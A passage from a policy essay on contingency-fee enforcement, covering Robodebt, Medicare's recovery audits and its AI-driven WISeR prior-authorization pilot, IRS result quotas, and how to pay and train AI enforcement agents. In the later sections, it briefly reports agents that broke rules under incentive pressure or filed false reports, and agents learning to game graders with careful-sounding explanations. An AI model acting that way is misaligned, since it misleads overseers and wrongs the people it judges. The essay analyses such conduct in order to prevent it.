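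Automation most clearly increased the scale of enforcement. Australian officers could review about 30,000 cases a year by hand, while Robodebt's designers planned 866,857 reviews over the life of the original measure. The manual limit had forced officers to start with the most suspicious cases. Without it, the department moved on to people it had little evidence against, much as enforcers file weaker cases when each case costs less to bring.

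The errors also became uniform, because averaging miscalculated the debts of people with irregular work across Australia. Uniform errors are easier to undo once somebody admits them. Australia could cancel every debt based on averaging without investigating each person, and New York could identify the tickets that came from one programming fault. Dutch officials had made separate judgements about thousands of families, which may be one reason the government has found it so hard to work out whom it wronged.

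The most damaging change was to the burden of proof. Before Robodebt, an officer who suspected an overpayment had to look for evidence of it, but under the scheme the claimant had to disprove it, and failing to respond counted as an admission. Michigan did something similar to people who may never have received the notice. Even a traffic ticket can cost more to fight than to pay. Frances Morrighan, a kindergarten teacher in Washington, took unpaid leave to contest a BusPatrol ticket more than a year after she received it. The judge agreed that something had blocked her view of the bus and waived the fine, but still charged her court costs.

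Robodebt dropped the search for employers' records because it took expensive staff time. An AI agent could write to the employer, read the payslips and work out what a claimant earned in each fortnight for very little money, which largely removes the financial reason for skipping that work. But a vendor paid a fee for each debt has no reason to spend even a small amount on evidence that would clear someone, unless the contract requires the search or makes a wrongful finding expensive.

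## Judging a live case: Medicare's reviewers paid from denied claims

Medicare has twice offered private companies a share of the money they save by identifying care that patients don't need. Since 2009, firms called Recovery Audit Contractors have checked hospital bills across the country after patients have gone home. Since January 2026, six technology companies have used AI to review requests for treatment before patients receive it, in a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The audits saved a lot of money without visible harm to patients, so they are the strongest precedent in WISeR's favour. But WISeR can stop a patient from being treated, whereas the audits took money back from hospitals.

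### Auditors who kept a share of what they recovered

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for most admissions, based mainly on diagnosis and treatment rather than length of stay. Short stays were therefore very profitable, and officials suspected hospitals were admitting people who didn't need inpatient care. In 2011 Medicare told the auditors, four firms that each covered one region, to look for unnecessary admissions and reclaim the payments.

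Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, describes how Medicare's reviewers worked. A firm's software flagged suspicious claims, and then a nurse or medical coder at the firm read the hospital's records and decided whether Medicare had overpaid. The firm kept 9% to 12.5% of the money Medicare reclaimed. Hospitals could ask the firm to reconsider and then take the case to higher levels of appeal. The fee was based on the amount left after appeals, so the firm earned nothing from a finding that a hospital overturned.

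The number of audits rose by 537% between 2010 and 2012, and the money reclaimed rose from $229 million to $3.15 billion. But 57% of the reviews people carried out in 2011 found nothing wrong, while 37% found that Medicare had overpaid and 6% that it had underpaid. Firms earned no fee for clearing a hospital, so these figures suggest that their reviewers did not demand money for every flagged file.

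In 2013, Medicare's Two Midnights rule barred the firms from questioning the need for a stay if the patient had spent at least two midnights in hospital. By 2015 Medicare had paused the programme to consider complaints from hospitals and others, and the firms were auditing far less.

### Savings, hospitals' costs and patients' health

Some of the four firms audited much more aggressively than others, so Shi compared neighbouring hospitals on either side of a regional boundary. Where the share of admissions audited was one percentage point higher, hospitals admitted 2% fewer patients, and the effect lasted after audits became rarer.

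Every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. About 89% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals stopped making, and 11% from payments the firms reclaimed. Shi estimates that the programme saved Medicare more than $9 billion between 2011 and 2015.

Hospitals spent between $178 and $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a one-time cost in 2011, when many hospitals bought software that checks a patient's records against Medicare's rules while doctors are still deciding whether to admit them. This spending is less wasteful than spending on disputes with auditors, because the software also helps hospitals avoid unnecessary admissions.

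Shi used a quirk of the Two Midnights rule to test whether patients suffered. Someone who reaches an emergency department at 1 a.m. must stay almost two full days to cross two midnights, while someone who arrives at 11 p.m. must stay only a little over one day. After the rule took effect, the stays of patients who arrived just after midnight were therefore more likely to be audited, and hospitals in Florida became less likely to admit these patients. The chance of admission fell by up to 25% among those who were moderately ill, but even they were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

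Return visits are a rough measure of health, and the Florida records did not include deaths. Emergency doctors had also at least examined the patients the hospital did not admit. Still, this is unusually good evidence that reviewers on a contingency fee can reduce low-value care.

Shi's study is weaker evidence for the contingency fee itself. It compared heavier with lighter auditing, and the firms in both cases earned a contingency fee, so it can't show whether auditors on a flat fee would have done as well.

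### How WISeR pays for a refusal

WISeR applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Traditional Medicare had rarely required *prior authorization*, or approval before treatment. The pilot now requires a review in six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington) for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. A doctor who doesn't ask in advance can still treat the patient, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

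The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays a vendor for each refusal that stands. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how it calculates the payment for a refused request. The example below uses invented figures for a procedure that costs Medicare $2,000.

| Step | How CMS sets it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Regional benchmark | Medicare's average payment for a visit that includes the procedure, based on the previous 12 months and leaving out the patient's share | $2,000 |
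| Discount | The share of such claims that Medicare refused as unnecessary in that state in 2025, here 10% | $1,800 |
| Payment rate | 25% for every service and state | $450 |
| Quality multiplier | 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's quality score, here 95% | $427.50 |

When a vendor denies a claim for treatment the patient has already received, CMS starts from the actual bill instead of a benchmark, and the other steps are the same.

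This is a contingency fee, and its 25% rate, before the discount and the quality multiplier, is twice the highest rate the hospital auditors earned. The auditors received a share of the money hospitals returned, whereas WISeR's vendors receive a share of estimated savings. In that estimate, a refused patient costs Medicare nothing. But a New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News (2026) that one patient gave up waiting for approval of a back procedure and went to the hospital for more expensive care.

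The discount is meant to prevent vendors from collecting a share of savings that Medicare was already making, but it only partly prevents this. Suppose a vendor with a top quality score receives 1,000 requests for the $2,000 procedure and refuses 100 of them, the same share that Medicare refused in 2025. Medicare saves nothing new but owes the vendor $45,000. If the vendor refuses 300, it earns $135,000, although a quarter of the savings from the 200 extra refusals would be $100,000.

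Before the pilot began, a Medicare spokesman told KFF Health News that vendors "are prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates". The payment formula has no bonus for reaching a particular denial rate, but it pays vendors only for denials that stand. For any given number of requests, a vendor's income therefore rises with its denial rate.

### What each safeguard catches and misses

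CMS argues that the safeguards listed in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* discourage vendors from refusing care that patients need. These safeguards are more substantial than critics sometimes acknowledge.

A licensed clinician has to review every refusal and confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's rules. This should catch the software's mistakes in reading a record. It also makes refusals more expensive for the vendor than approvals, which the software can issue on its own. But the clinician works for the vendor, and people who check a computer's conclusions often accept them too readily. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, and the reviewer still refused the spinal procedure because of numbness. Whether the software or a person misread the file, the clinician's review didn't catch the mistake.

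Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician each time. The vendor must pay for each review, and it loses its payment if it later approves the request within 120 days. CMS argues that this rewards vendors for getting the first decision right. These rules should restrain a vendor when doctors persist, but they do little for a patient whose doctor gives up.

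How much the rule restrains the vendor depends on the price of the treatment. Suppose a vendor spends $60 on the clinician's review when it wrongly refuses a request, and another $60 if the doctor resubmits and wins. If the payment is $450, wrongful refusals lose money only when doctors get more than about 76% of them reversed. For a $500 treatment with the same discount and a top quality score, the payment is $112.50 and the threshold falls to about 30%. On these assumptions, the rule protects people who need a cheap injection much better than people who need an expensive implant.

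CMS pays only once for each patient and service, so a vendor can't earn a second fee by refusing the same request again a week later. After 120 days, however, a new request counts as a first request, and refusing it can earn another payment. A vendor can also refuse a request because the paperwork is wrong or incomplete. If the doctor never corrects it, the vendor can earn as much as it would for stopping a useless operation.

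Audits are the only safeguard on the list that could catch a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges. CMS says it regularly checks vendors' decisions against its coverage rules, and the results count toward each vendor's quality score, along with its speed. But a vendor that earns 85% of the available points still receives full payment, and one with the worst possible score loses 10% of its payment. It could make up the loss by refusing about 11% more requests. CMS can also withhold payments or expel a vendor, and that threat probably matters more than the score, at least if vendors believe CMS will carry it out.

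CMS also takes back the vendor's payment when a patient or doctor wins an appeal. Recoupment on its own barely restrains a vendor whose cases cost little, as the filing threshold showed, and it is even weaker here because nobody can appeal a refused request directly. The patient has to get the treatment first, have Medicare refuse the bill, and then appeal, so a patient who can't risk paying for a nerve stimulator never gets the chance to appeal.

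Experience with Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, suggests that few people challenge a denial. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that 82% of people don't go further after a first denial, while more than 75% of appeals overturn the denial. Challenges may well be more common under WISeR, because doctors can resubmit online and want to be paid for the treatment.

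Finally, a doctor who makes at least ten requests and has at least 90% of them approved can get an exemption from review for a year or more. This spares careful doctors and should leave reviewers more time for suspicious requests. But a vendor earns nothing from an exempt doctor, and its own decisions determine who qualifies. If a doctor has made 20 requests and the vendor has refused two, a third refusal takes the approval rate below 90% and keeps the doctor under review.

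### The first eleven months

Much of what is known about WISeR's results comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes how the pilot uses AI, sued CMS for records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released more than 800 further pages in October, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. These included letters CMS sent between January and March questioning or warning four of the six vendors. Hanson (2026) describes the letters in detail in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) adds approval rates for Texas that the Washington Post reported.

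| State and vendor | Decisions | Problems that CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Cohere Health | Approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review | No letter among those released |
| Washington, Virtix Health | Refused more requests than it approved in the first three months | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and patterns of denials "that raise questions" |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Planned to approve every request until its software was ready | Online portal not working by 5 February, a month after the original deadline |
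| New Jersey, Genzeon | No rate reported | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days |
| Arizona, Zyter | No rate reported | Had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote in late February |
| Oklahoma, Humata Health | An "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval | No letter among those released |

According to EFF, two of the vendors alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. That is enough refusals to matter, but we can't tell from the count how many were wrong.

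The meaning of the Texas figures depends on when the physician's review took place. If it was the compulsory review before a refusal, doctors approved more than half of the requests that the software had not, which would mean that the safeguard was working. If it came after the vendor had told the patient's doctor no, more than half of the first refusals were overturned. Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but they review a different mix of services, so even the 84% figure doesn't show that the Texas vendor was too strict.

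Humata's chief executive gave the 88% figure only for cases in which the records already support approval, so it is not an overall approval rate. It leaves out every request that the company went on to refuse, and it implies that 12% of the requests that deserved approval did not get it immediately.

Delays are better documented than mistakes. CMS expects vendors to answer within three days, but one request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. Senator Maria Cantwell's *Snapshot Report* gives April figures for hospitals in Washington state. The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for decisions and had almost 100 patients waiting for steroid injections. In a survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks.

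Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the pilot, and the hospitals lose income when patients wait. But the delays are consistent with CMS's own letters. Cantwell's report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman whose back pain kept him from leaving the house. Virtix refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He could walk again after the injection.

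CMS responded to the delays by requiring Virtix to submit a plan to correct its missed 72-hour deadlines, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. CMS also told Innovaccer that it would withhold payments if the company missed more deadlines. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start. The letters released in October do not show that anyone lost care they needed.

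Doctors who treated patients first have also waited for their money. Jerry Sobel, a pain specialist near Phoenix, told KFF Health News in May that Medicare had not paid him for nine injections. A Zyter executive acknowledged a payment backlog going back to January.

### Congress and the pilot's future

There is a separate dispute over whether Medicare launched the pilot lawfully. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. GAO found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies (quoted in Hanson). CMS describes its vendors as applying Medicare's existing coverage rules, which the pilot doesn't change. Both descriptions can be true, because a company applying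 Medicare's rules still decides whether a particular patient meets them.

GAO's decision let opponents seek a vote on repeal without the usual risk of a filibuster. In June, Democrats also asked CMS for more data about the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The Senate rejected the repeal along party lines on 16 July, by 46 votes to 50.

Opposition has sometimes crossed party lines. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running. The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress could end the pilot in the bill that replaces it. If it doesn't, opponents may have a better chance after 3 January, when Democrats take control of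 both chambers.

The vendor agreements could otherwise keep the pilot running through 2031, and CMS may add more services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. Delays like those in Washington would be far more dangerous for these services. Abe Sutton, who runs the Medicare office responsible for WISeR, told KFF Health News that CMS was not currently considering any changes to the pilot's list of services.

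### The case for the reviews and the case against

Medicare has good reasons to review these services. Its spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, and its inspector general warned of fraud. An independent commission that advises Congress on Medicare reported that doctors overuse kyphoplasty, a procedure for spinal fractures. Needless surgery also harms patients, so a correct denial can protect them as well as the budget.

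Doctors earn more when their requests are approved, so if Medicare simply trusted them, it would still be relying on people with a financial incentive. Yaver (2026) strongly criticizes WISeR in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but accepts that paying doctors for each service can encourage them to order too many. Shi's results suggest that a reviewer with the opposite incentive can improve matters. Most of the benefit might come from requests that doctors stop making, which would not appear in any count of refusals.

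Critics reply that the pilot puts everyone through prior authorization to catch a few. Sutton acknowledged that only a small percentage of doctors and other providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who needs regular spinal injections, traveled ten hours for a single treatment because the approval required an extra trip. Yaver told KFF Health News that prior authorization may shift costs to patients and doctors instead of reducing them. CMS also pays other contractors to hear the additional appeals, so a full estimate of the savings would subtract both that expense and the vendors' fees.

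Critics are also right that Shi's findings don't transfer easily. A hospital that lost an audit had already treated its patient, and it had lawyers and administrators to contest the decision. Under WISeR, a wrongful refusal can leave someone in pain for weeks, even if the vendor later reverses it. CMS doesn't pay the vendor for that case, but the patient gets no compensation for the wait.

### How much the payment method explains

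The delays are poor evidence that the fee has corrupted the reviews, because a vendor earns nothing from a request it hasn't answered and lateness lowers its quality score. A rushed launch explains the delays better. CMS started the pilot about six months after announcing it, although Innovaccer had warned a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Innovaccer also described the volume of work as "substantially more" than it had projected, in slides prepared for doctors (Ohio State Medical Association, *CMS WISeR Model*, 2026).

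Innovaccer's early plan to approve every request went against its financial interest, since approvals earn nothing. The company told CMS that it had no other option. A vendor that cared only about maximising refusals would have looked for a different way to cope, though the fee may still have some influence.

The refusals and decision letters are more worrying. A blank or incomplete letter makes it harder for a doctor to work out what to correct. That lowers the chance of a successful resubmission and so raises the vendor's expected income. The simplest explanation may still be faulty software, because Zyter's failure to send letters came at the same chaotic stage. But CMS should treat missing explanations as more serious than late ones, because a vendor profits from not fixing them.

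Virtix's denial rate of more than half is harder to attribute to the fee. All six vendors work under the same formula, yet the Texas vendor approved 84% of requests, so the 25% rate alone presumably didn't determine how strict they were. Differences in software, staff or the requests themselves must account for much of the gap. The fee could still have made every vendor somewhat stricter, but we can't detect that by comparing the six with each other.

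High denial rates might also be correct. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so reviewers should find more to refuse than they would in a random sample of medical care. Some refusals may have happened because doctors were still learning what paperwork to send.

The official evaluation won't isolate the effect of the fee either. CMS plans to compare the pilot states with others on measures such as quality and how often patients receive the services, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). That comparison should show the combined effect of AI, prior authorization and a contingency fee, but it has no group in which similar companies review similar requests for a fixed fee.

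Even the total savings will be hard to measure for some services. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* points out that CMS introduced a separate flat-rate payment for skin substitutes on the day WISeR began. Spending on them could therefore have fallen sharply even if reviewers had refused no requests.

WISeR's vendors can be partly compared with Medicare's regular contractors, which already handle prior authorization for a few hospital procedures, including implanted spinal stimulators. CMS pays those contractors for the cost of the reviews, whatever they decide. If the vendors refused far more requests for similar patients, and independent doctors judged many of those refusals wrong, the fee would be a plausible cause. If the two groups refused about the same share, critics would need another explanation for the refusals.

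The most useful missing figure is how often the refusals that nobody reversed were wrong. CMS is well placed to find out, because it already has to identify those refusals, 120 days after each quarter ends, before it can pay the vendors. It could take a random sample of them, have doctors with no connection to the vendors review the files again, and ask the patients whether they ever received the treatment.

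## Choosing a different reward

CMS could have paid WISeR's vendors for the cost of their reviews, as it does Medicare's regular contractors. Whether that would have been the right choice depends on what the contingency fee was supposed to achieve. The classic argument for paying enforcers by results is that salaried enforcers may take bribes or avoid hard work. This doesn't apply to an AI agent itself, but the firm that runs it can still shirk by using a cheaper model, skipping searches or ignoring known faults.

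Paying by results makes most sense when the buyer can't see how much work someone is doing. A nineteenth-century police chief had this problem because he couldn't follow every constable around. With an AI agent, software can log every search the agent runs and every document it opens. An agency that receives those logs can specify the searches and refuse to pay if the agent skipped them, which removes much of the old case for paying by results.

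The case for paying by results is stronger when an agency can't specify the work in advance, such as finding a kind of fraud that nobody has noticed. A vendor that spends a year developing a new method needs some prospect of profit. The agency could pay by results only for such leads and leave the findings to someone on a flat fee, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests.

### What a doubtful case earns the vendor

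Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that someone broke a rule, and that person belongs to a group that contests only a tenth of wrongful findings. Most agencies would want the vendor to drop the case. The table uses invented prices to show what a vendor with no costs can expect to earn from the case.

| How the agency pays | Expected income from a finding | Expected income from clearing the person |
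|---|---|---|
| $100 per finding, repaid if overturned | $96 | $0 |
| Fixed fee of $20 per case | $20 | $20 |
| $50 for every correct decision | $30 | $20 |
| $20 for a correct finding, $80 for a correct clearance | $12 | $32 |
| $100 per finding, with a $900 penalty if overturned | $60 | $0 |
| The same penalty, plus random audits of 20% of findings | −$12 | $0 |

A *fixed fee* is the simplest alternative to a bounty. The vendor gains nothing by accusing an innocent person, and the agency can pay without first establishing who was guilty. But the vendor also gains nothing by being right, so it will favour whichever decision takes the least work. If an unanswered letter counts as an admission, that decision may well be a finding of guilt. A fee per case also rewards the vendor for opening more cases, so the agency should choose the cases itself and list the searches each one requires.

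Paying for *correct decisions in both directions* gives the vendor a reason to be accurate. Independent reviewers take a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to clear people, and work out the right answer for each. The agency then uses the results to estimate how many correct findings and correct clearances to pay for. If it pays the same for both, a finding is the more profitable choice whenever guilt is more likely than not. The agency can demand stronger evidence by paying more for clearances:

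filing threshold = clearance payment / (clearance payment + finding payment)

When a clearance pays $80 and a finding pays $20, the threshold is 80%. It is the same for people who never contest anything, because the reviewers don't wait for a complaint.

When violations are rare, this method can pay a vendor for doing no work. If only 500 of 10,000 people have broken a rule, a vendor could clear everyone without opening a file and earn $760,000 for its 9,500 correct clearances. The agency can subtract that sum and pay only for improvement over clearing everyone, which has the same effect as a $20 bounty with an $80 penalty for each wrongful finding. The reviewers also need some way to establish the right answer. Punjab's property tax formula provided one, but doctors may disagree about whether a back operation was necessary.

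### Penalties backed by random audits

A penalty larger than the reward makes weak cases unprofitable, but only if someone discovers the mistakes. In the earlier examples, an agent with no costs lost its $100 reward and paid a $900 penalty when a mistake was discovered. Its filing threshold was 80% against people who contest half of wrongful findings, but zero against people who contest a tenth of them.

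Independent random audits narrow this gap because they can catch a wrongful finding that nobody contests. If *a* is the contest rate and *s* is the share of findings that auditors check, the chance of catching a wrongful finding is

a + s(1 − a)

Auditing 20% of findings raises this chance from 50% to 60% for those who contest often and from 10% to 28% for those who rarely do. Substituting these figures for *a* in the threshold formula gives thresholds of 83% and 64%.

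The audits also make it very expensive to accuse people indiscriminately. In the earlier example, an agent filed against 10,000 people, 9,500 of them innocent, and its vendor still made $50,000 after appeals. With the audits, the vendor would lose $1,000 on each of 2,660 wrongful findings instead of on 950, and would lose $1.66 million overall.

The agency can get the same protection for less money by auditing only uncontested findings, since appeals already examine the rest. To raise the lower threshold to 80%, it could audit 44% of findings against those who rarely contest, or keep auditing 20% and raise the penalty to about $1,700. Without audits, the penalty would have to be $4,900.

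These figures assume that auditors recognise every wrongful finding they check. If they miss half, perhaps because they read the same thin file as the agent, the threshold for people who rarely contest findings falls from 64% to 47%. Auditors should therefore gather some evidence of their own, for instance by telephoning the person.

The agency also has to be able to collect the penalty. One of ICE's tracing contractors runs his firm from an apartment, and a firm that small might close before it paid $1.66 million. The agency can hold back part of each payment until the audits are complete, or require a bond. If it worries about ruining a vendor over a few honest mistakes, it can raise the penalty for each further error, much as Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores did for agents that filed false reports.

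### Paying for compliance and redirecting the fines

An agency could instead pay its vendor for overall compliance. It would estimate the violation rate from random checks each year and pay more if the rate fell. The vendor would then profit from preventing violations, for instance by suggesting a clearer application form.

The main difficulty is measuring whether the vendor has reduced violations. If an agency checks 1,000 random people a year and the violation rate seems to fall from 5% to 4%, the change could easily be chance. The agency would need to check about 10,000 a year to be reasonably confident that the fall was real. The rate may also fall for reasons unrelated to the vendor, or because the vendor has frightened eligible people out of applying. The agency should also track how many eligible people receive the benefit.

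Even large agencies may lack the necessary data. *Evaluation of Reduction in the Internal Revenue Service's Compliance Activities* (2000), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the IRS had no reliable measure of voluntary compliance. Its last full round of random audits had covered returns for 1988, and it had cancelled the next one as too expensive and intrusive. In *Modernizing America's Tax Agency*, its reorganisation plan, the IRS warned that without such a measure it might go back to judging itself by enforcement revenue.

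A blunter option is for legislatures to send fines to a *general fund* so that the enforcing body can't keep them. This requires no audits and no judgement about who was guilty. But in Ferguson, the officials who pressed the police chief for more fines also had to balance the city's budget. The money therefore has to go to a body that neither directs the enforcers nor sets their budget, such as a state government for city fines. A city that pays for enforcement and receives none of the fines may then enforce too little. A vendor that still takes 60% of ticket revenue, as BusPatrol does, also keeps its incentive even if the public share is redirected.

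### The American ban on judging tax staff by results

The IRS has tried for decades to stop managers from judging enforcement staff by the money they bring in. A 1959 policy ruled out using dollar totals to measure any individual's performance, and a 1988 law prohibited using enforcement results to evaluate collection staff. Yet in the 1990s the agency ranked its district offices on an index in which enforcement statistics made up about 70% of the score. District managers depended on this index even though their staff were officially exempt from it. The IRS later blamed this mismatch for "widespread violations" of its own rules.

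GAO's *IRS Personnel Administration* (1998) shows how the pressure reached staff. About 75% of the front-line employees surveyed believed that enforcement results had affected their latest evaluation. About 70% of those based this belief partly on what managers had said in meetings. But only 9% of employees had an evaluation that mentioned a prohibited result in writing. The managers' own quarterly certifications revealed even less of the pressure, with four confirmed violations in 368 certifications over two years.

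After hearings in which taxpayers described harassment, Congress passed the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998. Section 1204 bars the IRS from using records of enforcement results, such as dollars assessed or the number of seizures, to evaluate employees or suggest quotas. Managers may still judge whether an employee handled a particular case properly. They must also evaluate every employee on whether they treat taxpayers fairly, and supervisors must certify each quarter whether anyone has used enforcement results in the prohibited ways.

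Enforcement then collapsed, according to yearly figures in TRAC's *IRS Collection Enforcement* (2021). A *levy* takes money from a taxpayer's wages or bank account, a *lien* records the government's claim on property, and a *seizure* takes the property itself.

| Fiscal year | Levies | Liens | Seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3,659,417 | 543,613 | 10,090 |
| 1999 | 504,403 | 167,867 | 161 |
| 2000 | 219,778 | 287,517 | 74 |
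| 2005 | 2,743,577 | 522,887 | 512 |
| 2006 | 3,742,276 | 629,813 | 590 |
| 2010 | 3,606,818 | 1,096,376 | 605 |

The ban on judging tax collectors by their results was only one possible cause of the fall in liens, levies and seizures. It was part of a law that created 71 new issues of taxpayer rights, each requiring new procedures, and TIGTA blamed the fall mainly on the law's requirements and procedures as a whole. The IRS estimated that implementing the law took the equivalent of 3,000 full-time staff in 1999. The agency was also shrinking, and it had moved hundreds of auditors and collectors to answering taxpayers' questions.

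Part of the fall was intentional. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2015), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, describes the act as a mandate to rely less on these three measures. Some of the seizures that were no longer made would probably have achieved little, since GAO's *IRS Seizures* (1999) found that for 22% of the taxpayers affected, seizures had raised little money and done little to settle the debt. Enforcement revenue fell much less than seizures did, from $38 billion in 1996 to $32.9 billion in 1999.

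The recovery is more informative than the collapse because it suggests that an agency can enforce on a very large scale without judging individual enforcers by their results. By 2006 levies and liens had passed their 1997 levels, although section 1204 was still in force. An October 2005 rule change allowed quantity goals for whole units, according to the IRS's *Uses of Section 1204 Statistics*, but most of the recovery had already happened by then. TRAC warns that the IRS has revised some of these figures by as much as 300%, so this inference rests on the broad pattern rather than on small differences between years.

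Enforcement fell again in 2025, although the ban did not change that year. According to the tax blog Taxgirl (2026), the number of IRS employees in auditing and collection dropped from 27,217 to 19,612 in a year. Staffing is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the earlier fall too.

It is harder to tell how well managers obey the ban. TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025) found no prohibited use of results in the three units it checked. The audits for the previous three years found 12, 13 and 7 violations. But the three units employ only about a tenth of the staff covered, and the main auditing and collection divisions were not among them. The auditors also searched written evaluations, whereas in 1998 managers applied most of the pressure verbally.

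An agency could enforce a similar ban on AI agents more easily, because a prompt is always in writing. Keeping fees, targets and revenue totals out of the prompt is sensible because agents in the experiment by Li and colleagues broke rules almost as often when the prompt merely mentioned what depended on a result. The agent may still need to know how much a particular person owes.

A vendor could hide revenue from its agent but still keep whichever version earns the most, which would recreate the district index of the 1990s. The ban should also cover how the vendor chooses between versions and how it pays its own managers. The ban's wording matters too. A New York law, reproduced by FindLaw, only forbids the state's tax department from making enforcement results the "primary criterion" for evaluating collection staff. Under a similar rule, a vendor could still base 40% of its agent's score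 on findings.

### Outcomes as a training signal

Developers have a different reason to reward an agent for results: training on past results is cheaper than paying experts to review cases. A program can score an agent against a million old cases overnight by checking which findings stood, while having experts read even a few thousand files is expensive. This argument depends on whether the recorded outcomes are true, not on anyone being lazy or corrupt.

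Findings that nobody appeals are often wrong. Michigan's review reversed 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. A developer who had trained an agent on those records before the review, and treated every finding that hadn't been overturned as correct, would have rewarded the agent for repeating the old system's mistakes. A few thousand cases checked by independent reviewers would be a far better basis for training. These cases should include people the old system never suspected, and the agent should be rewarded for correctly clearing people as well as for correctly identifying fraud.

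Developers can also reward the agent's evidence and reasoning. Graders might check whether the agent opened the employer's records, whether the page it cites supports its claim, and whether it considered an innocent explanation. This helps most when nobody can establish the right answer, and it also reduces the reward for lucky guesses.

If developers add these scores together, giving ten points for a finding and two for good evidence, an unsupported finding still scores far better than a careful decision to drop the case. A safer rule gives a finding no points unless the required evidence is in the file. The agent may also learn to write explanations that sound careful, so graders should rely more on the log of what it opened than on those explanations.

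Under a *hard limit on error rates*, the agent can't make up for mistakes by finding more money. The agency might suspend an agent whenever audits suggest that more than 5% of its findings are wrong. If auditors check 59 randomly chosen findings and all are correct, the agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. WISeR's quality multiplier, by comparison, reduces a vendor's payment by at most 10%.

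A vendor could evade such a limit by adding easy cases. If 80 of its 1,000 findings are wrong, it can cut its error rate from 8% to 4% by adding 1,000 petty findings that are certain to be right. The agency should therefore apply the limit separately to each type of case and to each group of people. It also needs to estimate how many violations the agent misses, because an agent that never accuses anyone will never exceed the limit.

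### Seeking revenue while still measuring the truth

Several of these methods require checks on randomly chosen people, and each check takes staff time that could have gone to a more promising case. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested how much revenue the IRS would lose if it chose audits partly at random. They treated returns from the agency's random audits between 2006 and 2014 as the whole population. Each year their software chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and learned from the results after a delay.

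The purely revenue-seeking version picked the returns with the highest predicted corrections. The alternative, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, groups returns with similar predictions. It then draws groups at random, with better odds for the more suspicious ones, and picks a random return from each group drawn. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the researchers can correct for the oversampling of suspicious returns. In the estimate for the whole population, a return that had one chance in two of selection counts twice, and a return that had one chance in 100 counts 100 times.

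| How the software chose returns | Unreported tax found | Average error in the population estimate | Variation between runs (standard deviation) | Audits with little or no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted correction | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

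Adaptive Bin Sampling found about 5% less money than the revenue-seeking version, a difference that could be chance. Its estimate of the population's unreported tax was almost exactly right when averaged over 20 runs. But a real agency gets only one run, and single estimates varied so much that the revenue-seeking version's would often have been closer. An agency can reduce that variation by auditing more returns or combining several years, but neither reliably removes a bias.

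A simpler method is to choose a fixed share of audits at random and the rest by predicted correction. Audits chosen this way found $41.3 million, though an estimate based on the random share alone varied even more. For an agency that wants to start auditing its vendor next month, this method may be good enough.

The software in this simulation could not raise its score by inventing a debt, because it only chose whom to audit, and human examiners had already established what each person owed. An agent that both selects people and makes the findings could raise its score that way. This is another reason to use revenue as a reward only for choosing cases, if at all. Taxpayers in the simulation also couldn't change their behaviour in response to the audits, as real ones might.

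### Telling an agent about penalties

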